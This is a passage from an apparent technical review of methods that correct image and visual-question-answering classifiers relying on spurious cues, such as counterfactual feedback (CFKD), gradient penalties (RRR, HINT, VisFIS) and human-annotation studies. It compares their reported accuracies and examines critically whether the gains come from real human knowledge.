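Developers also need to decide when to stop. Validation accuracy can mislead them because ordinary validation images contain the false cue, so CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true. As the classifier comes to rely on the right feature, more of the edits should change that feature. Bender and colleagues reported a test of this in 2023 on colon tissue, where the false cue was the strength of a stain. Feedback accuracy peaked in the same round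 as accuracy on unbiased images, but validation accuracy did not.

### Accuracy on five collections

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* compares CFKD with other corrections on five collections. In the first, the label is whether a small square is dark or bright, and the false cue is the background's brightness. The second shows smiling and unsmiling celebrities, with a copyright tag whose opacity correlates with the label. In the third, the label is blond hair and the cue is gender. The fourth contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. The fifth is the follicle collection, where class and size are naturally linked.

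For the first four, the team used only 1,000 images for training and validation and set the correlation between cue and label at 0.96, so 98% of the images in each class had the usual cue and ten did not. Delzer and Bender ran the same comparison and also reported worst-group accuracy. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy over the four groups, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Correction | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Cancer tissue | Follicles |
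|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 / 1.8 | 51.3 / 7.3 | 72.7 / 38.2 | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 / 50.3 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| ClArC, projective | 78.6 / 37.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 / 53.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
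| CFKD | 94.5 / 88.3 | 79.6 / 51.2 | 79.1 / 52.1 | 78.7 / 45.9 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD has the highest average accuracy on four of the five collections, but the highest worst-group accuracy only on the squares and the smiling faces. On the cancer tissue, it classified less than half of its worst group correctly, while RR-ClArC classified 68.7% of its worst group correctly. The follicle results are too close to rank the methods, since the test set has only about 150 images.

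Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but it is not an independent check of CFKD. Both also worked on the 2025 paper, and their five averages for CFKD match that paper's exactly, though some of the other figures differ. For follicles, the 2025 paper reports 73.3% for last-layer retraining, more than ten points behind CFKD, whereas the later study puts it 1.2 points behind.

The setting also disadvantaged the other methods. In the first four collections, last-layer retraining had only eight images per group, all from the original training set. The networks usually classified these images perfectly already, so retraining had little to learn from them. Kirichenko and colleagues had used far more images, all new to the network. Developers also had to choose settings for every method except CFKD by group accuracy on a validation set with two images in each rare group, which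 Delzer and Bender consider unreliable.

However, these methods received correct group labels, which CFKD does not need. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups by clustering explanation maps, much as the leaf team had done. This worked well only for the squares. In one version of the cancer data, the clusters reflected a black bar on some slides instead of the colour of the stain. When RR-ClArC used labels from the clusters, its average on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's.

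CFKD's advantage was smaller when it started from a large pretrained model. On the cancer tissue, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies* reports 70.6% for a simple classifier on top of UNI, a model pretrained on pathology images. The figure rose to 73.6% with last-layer retraining and to 75.2% with CFKD.

### Four teachers

All the CFKD figures in the table rely on feedback from a trained network, the oracle, rather than from people. The researchers trained it for the same task on data without the false cue. If the oracle gave an edited image the original label, they treated the edit as false. Using an oracle made large experiments practical. Delzer and Bender generated four edits for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 per collection, and a person spending five seconds on each would need more than five hours to judge one collection.

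The oracle also gives CFKD information that a developer would not normally have. Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that anyone with enough unbiased data to train an oracle should train the classifier on that data directly. The oracle results therefore show what CFKD can do with an accurate teacher, but not whether people would be accurate enough.

The 2025 paper compares the oracle with three other teachers, but only on the squares, using a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of correction.

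- The human teacher saw each original beside its edit and chose whether to add the edit to the training set or discard it.
- The mask teacher was a rule. It added up the size of the change at every pixel, counting pixels on the relevant object as positive and all others as negative. An edit that changed the small square by 5 units and the background by 40 would score −35, so the rule would treat it as false.
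- The random teacher kept or discarded edits with equal probability.

The oracle, the human and the mask rule all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. By contrast, studies of visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture, found that random annotations could help about as much as real ones.

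The random teacher's failure mainly shows that wrong labels do harm, though the paper takes it as proof that the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. For example, when the generator had really brightened a dark square, the random teacher could still add the picture with the label "dark". A better control would keep every edit with its original label, without consulting a teacher. If a classifier relies almost entirely on the background, nearly all its edits are false, and this control would label nearly all of them correctly.

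As another control, and a more direct test of the effect of adding images, the team used the same diffusion model to make varied copies of the training images without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. This raised average accuracy to 54.9% on the squares and 63.1% on the smiling faces, well short of CFKD, and had no effect on the other three collections.

Some of CFKD's gain may still be unrelated to the false cue, since CFKD improved the classifier even when cue and label were uncorrelated. The paper suggests that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown false cues. The classifier may also just have benefited from extra images labelled by a better network. Letting the oracle label the untargeted copies would help separate these effects.

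Two experiments from 2023 also used human judgement. In one, the researchers judged follicle pairs in three rounds of 100 edits. Afterwards, the generator turned a growing follicle into a primordial one by removing granulosa cells instead of changing the size. The researchers had no unbiased follicle images at the time, so they reported example pictures but no accuracy. In the other, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs whose brightness always went with the label. Human judgements worked about as well as the oracle's, and so did a quicker procedure in which a person marked whole clusters of similar edits as false. These results are encouraging, but hair colour and the brightness of a square are easy for anyone to judge.

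### Cues that fill the whole image

The brightness experiment also shows the main advantage of edits over maps, which is that edits can reveal a cue that covers the whole image. Bender and colleagues brightened or darkened whole photographs by up to 24 of 255 levels, and in another version gave them a slight colour tint. A map of either cue would highlight the entire image. When the cue always went with the label, the uncorrected classifiers' accuracy on unbiased test images fell to as low as 50%, no better than guessing. CFKD brought accuracy closer to the oracle's 91%.

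An edit can be more specific than a map, even for a cue with a clear location. A map that highlights the copyright tag does not show whether the classifier responded to a faint tag or a bold one, but an edit that fades the tag does. In the test on blond hair and gender, edits added or removed make-up before the correction and changed the hair colour afterwards.

The teacher does not have to identify the cue, whereas an annotator working with a map has to notice it and mark it. Bender and colleagues say that in some of the brightness pairs it is not obvious what the generator changed. A person can still see that the hair is dark in both pictures and reject the edit.

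But the teacher must be able to recognise the true class in an edited image. Nobody could have done that for the infected leaf discs without visible spots, so masks of the agar are better feedback for those discs.

### When the generator misses the cue

CFKD can correct only the cues that the edits expose, so its results depend a good deal on the generator. ACE, an older generator, did almost as well as SCE on the smiling faces, where the cue was a small tag, reaching 79.4% accuracy. On the squares and the cancer tissue, where the cue covers most or all of the image, ACE left accuracy the same as without correction. According to the 2025 paper, some generators favour features that take up few pixels. With two others, DiME and FastDiME, accuracy on the cancer tissue fell from 55.3% without correction to 48.4% and 50.8%.

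SCE can also fail. Delzer and Bender made a second version of the cancer data in which 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital but the healthy images came equally from both. On this version, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised average accuracy to 81.0% and worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

Feedback accuracy may not reveal such a failure. If the generator never changes the stain, the teacher never sees an edit that depends on it, and the score can approach 100% while the classifier still uses the stain. SCE's second edit reduces this risk but may still miss some cues.

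CFKD also required the most computation of the methods, because the generator has to search for each edit separately. All five tasks had two classes, so each image had only one possible change of class. A task with ten digits would have nine for every image.

### Masks from the making of synthetic images

Image editing can also supply masks without an annotator, because the program that makes a synthetic image can record which parts it changed. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) call this record the image's provenance. They use it instead of an annotator's mask in a penalty much like RRR's, which they apply to the input gradients of the correct class's raw score.

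For their main test of false cues, Nagano and colleagues used ALIA, an existing method that changes the backgrounds of training photographs according to text prompts. To find the mask, they compared each edited picture with its original, pixel by pixel, and treated pixels that had changed a lot as background and the rest as the object. The table gives percentage accuracy on 200 bird species, on wild animals photographed in different places, and on Waterbirds.

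| Training | Bird species | Wild animals | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| ALIA's edited images | 71.7 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| Edited images and gradient penalty | 72.0 | 84.4 | 80.7 |

The penalty raised overall accuracy by 9.3 points on Waterbirds, where the background is a deliberate false cue, and by less than one point on the other two collections. We would expect this pattern if the penalty reduced reliance on the background. However, overall accuracy doesn't show how well the network did on waterbirds over land, and it can't be compared with the worst-group figures for boxes and phrases.

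Nagano and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the masks capture the object accurately and that many include leftover background. Enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% lowered the score on Waterbirds by less than one point. This is a fairly mild test, because a mask with slightly wrong edges still covers most of the bird.

They also tested whether the masks mattered, using a different task in which a network trained only on species labels had to locate the bird. The training images came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Accuracy was 62.3% without the penalty, 60.5% with random masks, 61.1% with a penalty on the whole image and 65.1% with the real masks. The real masks therefore improved accuracy on this task, but the paper reports no such control for Waterbirds.

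CutMix records exactly which photograph each pixel came from, but not which pixels show the bird. If the rectangle contains a gull over water, the penalty stops the score for "gull" from depending on pixels outside the rectangle, but the water inside still counts as relevant. ALIA's edits come closer to separating bird from background, but only because someone has told the generator to change the background.

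## Random annotations and real annotators

Nagano and colleagues found that real masks helped their network locate birds, but random masks did not. Many experiments with explanation feedback don't include a comparison with random annotations, so they can't show that the improvement came from what people know. An extra term in the loss changes training whatever annotations it uses, and random ones might help just as much, as researchers found in visual question answering.

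### How HINT uses people's attention

In visual question answering, the false cue is often in the question. If bananas are usually yellow in the training data, a model can answer "What color are the bananas?" without using the picture. VQA-CP, a standard broken-cue test, changes how common each answer is between training and testing. The usual answer to questions that begin "What sport" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

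In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model rely more on the picture. They used marks from an earlier study, in which people saw a blurred picture with a question and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. The marks covered 40,554 picture-question pairs, about 6% of the data.

Their model, UpDn, receives a picture as a set of regions proposed by an object detector. HINT ranks the regions by how much attention people paid to them, and again by the network's importance score $\alpha_r$, which is the summed gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the features of region $r$. The loss is

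$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S} \left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right| + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders. Suppose people rank a skateboard first, a boy second and a fence third, and the network's scores for them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The network wrongly puts the skateboard below the boy, which adds 0.4 to the loss, and below the fence, which adds 0.2. It ranks the boy above the fence, as people do, so that pair adds nothing.

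HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. The rank correlation between the network's importance scores and people's attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. On questions with neither a yes/no nor a numerical answer, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points.

The model's built-in attention weights control how much each region contributes to a summary of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues also trained these weights to match human attention, but accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve. They suggest that the later layers can ignore the picture even when the attention weights look right. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

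### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the HINT experiment with deliberately useless marks. One version reversed people's scores, so the least relevant regions counted as most important. Two others used random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass over the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQA-CPv2 is the version of the broken-cue test they used, and VQAv2 is the ordinary dataset, where the usual answers stay the same.

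| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, people's marks | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed marks | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random marks | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random marks | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| No marks, all answers pushed towards zero | 75.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |

On the broken-cue test, people's marks raised the score by at most 0.2 points more than useless marks did, and the differences were not statistically significant. Results were similar for a related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), which scored 49.1% with people's marks and between 49.1% and 49.2% with useless ones.

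HINT lost less accuracy on VQAv2 with people's marks than with random marks. People's marks also made the network's most important region more likely to be relevant, but it was relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers. The improvement in the explanations evidently did not produce the gain on VQA-CPv2.

Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss acts as general regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell in every version. They argue that the network forgot some of the usual answers, which helps when those answers change but hurts when they don't. Selvaraju and colleagues had also reported a small gain on VQAv2, but they continued training on all its questions. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with marks, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments, accuracy on VQAv2 fell.

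To test their account, they replaced HINT's ranking loss with a term that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. This worked as well as HINT (last row of the table). Applying it to only 1% of the training questions gave 48.9%.

Why this term helps is less clear. Suppose "tennis" is the right answer to 80% of similar training questions and "football" to 20%. Ordinary training pushes their scores towards 0.8 and 0.2. With the added term at equal weight, the ideal scores are half as large, 0.4 and 0.1, so "tennis" still scores higher. The term must therefore change the answers by disturbing training before the network reaches the ideal scores. This is consistent with forgetting, but doesn't explain why the network forgets the usual answers more than it forgets how to use the picture.

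The result also doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers. In that case the false cue was in the words, and HINT's marks cover only the picture, so they can't mark the cue as something to ignore. When the cue was a grey square that a mask could cover, RRR improved only a small fraction as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones.

### A method that needs the right marks

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, developed a method for visual question answering that does depend on the marks. They add four terms to the prediction error:

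- The model should still answer correctly when the program hides the irrelevant regions.
- When only irrelevant regions remain, the model should give every answer about the same probability.
- The importance scores of irrelevant regions should be close to zero, as in RRR.
- The importance scores as a whole should resemble people's.

The first two terms test the model's answer directly by hiding regions, so they don't depend on the quality of an explainer. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose usual answers differ from those in training. Ying and colleagues used UpDn on synthetic scenes (CLEVR-XAI) and two sets of real pictures (GQA and VQA-HAT). They chose their settings on questions without this change, which avoids tuning on the broken-cue test.

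| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Regions hidden at random, no marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With random marks, VisFIS did worse than no correction on all three datasets, so not just any extra loss of this kind would help. But this comparison favors VisFIS because random marks can do harm, like the random teacher for edited image pairs. They train the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, and to give uncertain predictions when the relevant regions are visible. Hiding regions at random without any marks is a stricter control, and VisFIS with real marks beat it by between 1.9 and 4.7 points.

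The smallest gain was on VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets whose marks came from people sharpening blurred pictures. For CLEVR-XAI, a program outlined the relevant objects exactly. VQA-HAT also had the fewest training questions, so the quality of its marks may not explain the small gain. On CLEVR-XAI, the gain shrank to 1.1 points with LXMERT, a model already trained on other pictures and text.

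VisFIS also did not improve accuracy by making the explanations look more human. On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy rose by seven points, but the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the marks fell from 0.29 without correction to 0.23 with VisFIS. Across all the models tested on this dataset, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14 with how closely the explanations matched the marks.

Ying and colleagues then grouped individual answers by how faithful the explanation was. An explanation counted as faithful if keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the model's confidence, or if removing them reduced it. Among the most faithful explanations, those that matched the marks best came with a correct answer about 90% of the time, and those that matched worst about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, the match with the marks was essentially unrelated to accuracy. These are correlations,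 but they suggest that an explanation resembling human marks is reassuring only after someone has checked that it reflects the model's behaviour.

Such checks did not help predict how well whole models would do when the usual answers changed. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed ones. Adding measures of how the model responded to hidden regions gave a correlation of 0.852.

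### Tests that a model can pass without the picture's relevant parts

Both the criticism of HINT and the case for VisFIS rely on tests where the usual answers differ from those in training. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether a model has to use the relevant regions to do well on such tests. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 14.2% of the questions correctly while relying on the relevant regions and 36.2% without relying on them. On a version of VQA-HAT split as Ying and colleagues proposed, the figures were 11.8% and 33.9%.

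A higher score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the right part of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues' results also can't settle whether marks teach a model to use the right regions, because doing so barely raises the score on their main test.

Reich and Schultz made a test in which guessing the usual answer doesn't work. They took questions whose answer is an object in the picture, such as a cat, and changed the description of that object to a dog or a bird while keeping the question the same. This gave the same question up to ten new answers. The edit was easy because the models received pictures as lists of described objects instead of pixels.

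UpDn scored 16.3% on the edited questions and 40.1% on the originals. Reich and Schultz then corrected the object descriptions in the training data so that the information needed for each answer was present and accurate. UpDn's score on the edited questions rose to 64.4%, but its score on the originals barely changed, so ordinary test accuracy would have shown almost none of the improvement.

This training did not penalize or reward explanations. The models may have ignored the relevant regions partly because an object detector had often described them wrongly. If so, marking those regions as important would not make them more informative. Running HINT and VisFIS on the edited questions would show more directly whether marking regions can have the same effect as this training.

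### How well people correct an explanation

Even a method that works well with accurate marks needs people who can supply them. Most experiments don't test whether people can, because they take masks from existing outlines or from the program that drew the false cue. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 713 people recruited online. The studies tested whether the order of good and bad explanations affects the quality of people's corrections.

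Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a blue box that supposedly showed why a classifier had detected the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had placed the boxes. Some boxes fitted the face perfectly, some overlapped it by a quarter, and some missed it completely.

In the first study, 359 people judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. After correction, the boxes covered an average of 75% to 76% of the true face area in every group. Image difficulty affected coverage far more than order did, with 88% coverage on easy images and 62% on difficult ones.

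The order in which people saw errors most clearly affected how they corrected wrong boxes on difficult images. The final boxes of people who saw many errors early overlapped the wrong ones by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would have overlapped them by about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Seeing many errors early therefore made people slightly less inclined to follow the classifier, though all three groups rated its accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

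The second study, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants that the model was being updated with everyone's feedback, and showed all groups the same second session, in which coverage was 78%. Their experience in the first session had no significant effect on how much they then agreed with the classifier.

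These results are more reassuring than those of an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people who first saw correct outputs relied too much on the system. Pesenti and colleagues point out that those participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. In the new studies, order effects were small enough that a developer would gain more by giving annotators clearer images or more time than by changing the order.

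A bigger concern is that people sometimes damaged explanations that were already right. When difficult images started with a perfect box, participants' final boxes covered only 67% of the face in the first study and 74% in the second. Some of this feedback, if used for training, would have pushed the classifier to ignore part of the face.

The task was also easier than most real corrections in one respect. Participants knew that the box should contain a face, so they never had to decide whether a feature was a legitimate reason for the label. The update was fictitious, so the studies can't show whether feedback of this quality would improve a classifier.

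### Steering a bird classifier

A person can also change which parts of an image a classifier uses and see the new answer at once, instead of marking an explanation for later training. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this with a classifier for 200 bird species and found that it did not always improve accuracy. The classifier divides a photograph into 49 patches and compares them with patches of similar training photographs. Users could select which patches it compared. Their choices affected only the decision on that photograph and did not retrain the model, so the study tested whether steering helps people judge an answer, not whether feedback removes a bias.

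Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was right for half the photographs. In one condition they saw a fixed explanation consisting of five training photographs with the matching patches marked. In the other they could also steer the classifier, and did so about twice per photograph.

| Explanation | All answers judged correctly (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) |
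|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 72.7 | 85.2 | 60.1 |
| With steering | 73.6 | 86.8 | 59.4 |

Steering made no significant difference, and people had much more trouble rejecting wrong answers than accepting right ones. They rejected a wrong answer 65.4% of the time if the classifier switched to the right species after they changed the patches, but only 52.6% of the time if it kept its answer. People apparently took a stable answer as a sign that it was correct, although a classifier can make the same mistake from several parts of a bird.

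Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering might help more with cluttered scenes, because the birds in these photographs were mostly centred and easy to see. In most cases the classifier was already using suitable patches. This would also limit how much a mask could help, since a person has nothing useful to mark when the classifier uses the right patches but predicts the wrong species.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

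Feedback on explanations is most valuable when it reveals a false cue that the developers don't know about. The husky experiment suggested that maps are good at revealing such cues, but the snow was an obvious cue, and the wrong predictions gave the students a strong hint.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they calculated a spurious score:

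$$SC = P\big(f(\text{image with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(\text{image without cue}) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network's predicted class and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding a tag to 100 images makes the network assign 90 of them to class $j$, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network biased if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1. This let them compare explanations from networks whose behaviour they knew.

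The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who knew what to look for and had images that contained it, but they worked less well for the blur. The next test simulated a developer who doesn't know the cue and has only images without it. On such images, the explanations for biased and normal networks were too similar for any method to identify the biased ones conclusively. The maps also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a cue it did not use. An annotator who trusted such a map would spend time correcting a bias that did not exist.

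The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance about the possible false cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: maps, scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

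If people didn't know the cue in advance, none of the explanations helped them detect the biased networks. Even when they did know it, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. Someone has to name a concept before it can be scored, so these scores can only test for a cue someone already suspects. Refusing to recommend a classifier is an imperfect sign that a participant noticed its false cue, but participants also had to give their reasons.

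*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) does not accept so general a conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explainers on unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. Even so, a person who sees only one set of explanations may miss a difference that a program can measure between two sets.

### When the cue is missing from the picture

Sometimes a map can't show the false cue because the cue isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified sheep as cows.

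For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The network erred because the square was absent, but Grad-CAM can highlight only what is present. A person who saw this map could correct the label but would find nothing wrong in the explanation to mark.

Bacha and George therefore searched the training images for the source of the error. For a training image and a test image, they calculated

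$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where each gradient shows how the network's weights $\theta$ would have to change to affect the loss on that image. If $S$ is positive, a small training step that improves the prediction for the training image should also improve it for the test image. The derivative of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of the parts that matter most to this connection. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image showed a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

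They checked such maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 10% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. This reduced the loss on the related test image by 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The maps therefore contained information about what the network learns from an image, though the test did not involve a false cue.

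In the sheep experiment, a simpler approach, making an ordinary map of almost any training image of a sheep, might well have also shown the red square. Such a map would follow the recommendation of Adebayo and colleagues to make maps for images that contain the suspected cue and for the class associated with that cue. Tracing an error back to the training data should be more useful when the cue appears in only a small share of the images, because someone inspecting a random sample could easily miss it.

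## When a correction hides the bias

Penalizing explanations leaves a hidden bias when the classifier keeps using the false cue in a way the explainer does not detect. The corrected leaf network probably had a mild hidden bias, since its accuracy still fell when the team changed the background.

### A cue that decides the answer without a gradient

Let $x$ be the strength of a cue, such as a coloured patch beside a mole, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully present. Suppose that a unit inside the classifier reads the cue as

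$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}$$

and that the score for "harmless" is $s = 4h - 2$, which the classifier turns into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The unit then works like a switch.

| Cue strength | Score | Probability of "harmless" | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no patch) | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.0036 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 1 (patch) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.0036 |

Removing the patch changes the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so the patch determines the prediction. But the gradient is close to zero both with and without the patch. It is large only for a half-strength patch, which no training image contains.

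For two classes, the RRR penalty is $\big((1-2p)\,\tfrac{ds}{dx}\big)^2$. With the patch present, the first classifier's penalty is 0.0000077, or about 0.008 after multiplying by the weight of 1,000 that Ross and colleagues mostly used. A second classifier that computes the score as $s = 4x - 2$ gives the same answers on both images, but its gradient is 4 everywhere, so its penalty is 9.3, or 9,300 after weighting. The penalty would push training away from the second classifier, but turning it into the first would reduce the penalty almost as much as making it ignore the patch.

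The example is artificial, and real training may not produce such a model. A slope of 20 requires large weights, which RRR's third term penalizes. Still, the explanation error itself does not rule out the switch.

### Four explainers on the same digits

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tested corrected networks with explainers that had not been used to correct them. They used the digits with grey squares and measured the wrong-reason score (WR), the share of the square that a map marks as important. The table gives WR for four explainers, then accuracy on test images with random shades, all in per cent.

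| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 37.9 | 97.1 |
| HINT | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 | 96.6 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 98.9 |

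RRR penalises input gradients, and its WR measured on them fell from 23.1 to 0.0, but it was still 13.3 on Grad-CAM and 32.1 on LIME. RRR-G, which penalises Grad-CAM maps, likewise had its lowest WR on Grad-CAM, with 11.9 remaining on input gradients. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a low score on the explainer used in training does not reliably show that the cue has lost its influence. This is clearly right, because training lowers that score directly. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that developers can even tune a network to display misleading maps while losing only about 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy.

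Friedrich and colleagues also write that the corrected networks still rely on wrong reasons, but their results do not show this. The squares in the test images have random shades, so if the square determined 5% of a network's answers, the network would get about 4.5% of the images wrong as a result. RRR scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained without squares. The squares can therefore determine very few of its answers, though they might still affect its confidence.

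The paper also gives no score for a network trained without squares, so it is unclear what WR an unbiased network would have. LIME's WR is between 32 and 38 after every correction except HINT, including counterexamples, which weaken the link between shade and digit in the training data. LIME may simply produce values in this range on these images. A map that marked a third of all pixels at random would have a WR of about 33.

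Integrated gradients give some evidence against a hidden switch in the RRR network. For a single input, the summed gradients account for the full change in the score, so in the worked example the patch would get a value of 4.0, however flat the score is at the two ends. On the digits, WR measured with integrated gradients was 0.0 after RRR.

HINT shows the opposite pattern on the digits, where its network recovered most of the lost accuracy but its maps marked the squares about as much as the uncorrected network's did. On the clothing images with squares, HINT's maps had similar WRs, 29.4 on input gradients and 27.8 on Grad-CAM, but accuracy was only 58.2%, no better than without correction. A high WR therefore accompanied a large recovery in accuracy on the digits and none on the clothing. Ranking the corrections on clothing by their Grad-CAM WR would also have put RRR-G (4.6) ahead of RRR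 (24.2), although RRR was more accurate, at 89.4% against 78.6%.

### Penalising several explainers at once

If one explainer can miss a cue, an obvious response is to penalise several. Friedrich and colleagues add their explanation errors together, each with its own weight:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_{\text{exp},i}$$

The table shows WR on the digits and broken-cue accuracy on both datasets, in per cent.

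| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| RRR and RBR | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 98.9 | 89.5 |
| RRR and RRR-G | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| RRR, RRR-G and RBR | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR and HINT | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 27.4 | 94.4 | 89.4 |

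The combinations made the maps cleaner without making the networks more accurate. RRR alone had already recovered the accuracy, so there was little left to gain. RRR with HINT had the lowest LIME score in the table, but it was 4.4 points less accurate on the digits than RRR alone. This resembles the skin lesion results, where WR fell without any gain in accuracy.

Using several penalties should make a cue harder to hide, because the network has to satisfy all of them at once. The worked example would satisfy a penalty on input gradients but not one on integrated gradients. But once developers add an explainer to the training, they can no longer use it as an independent check. After training with all three penalties, LIME was the only explainer in the experiment that wasn't closely related to one in the loss. Its score fell from 32.1 to 27.9, but without a score from an unbiased network, nobody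 can tell whether 27.9 is still too high. Each added explainer also increases the computation.

### Why a local penalty needs a smooth model

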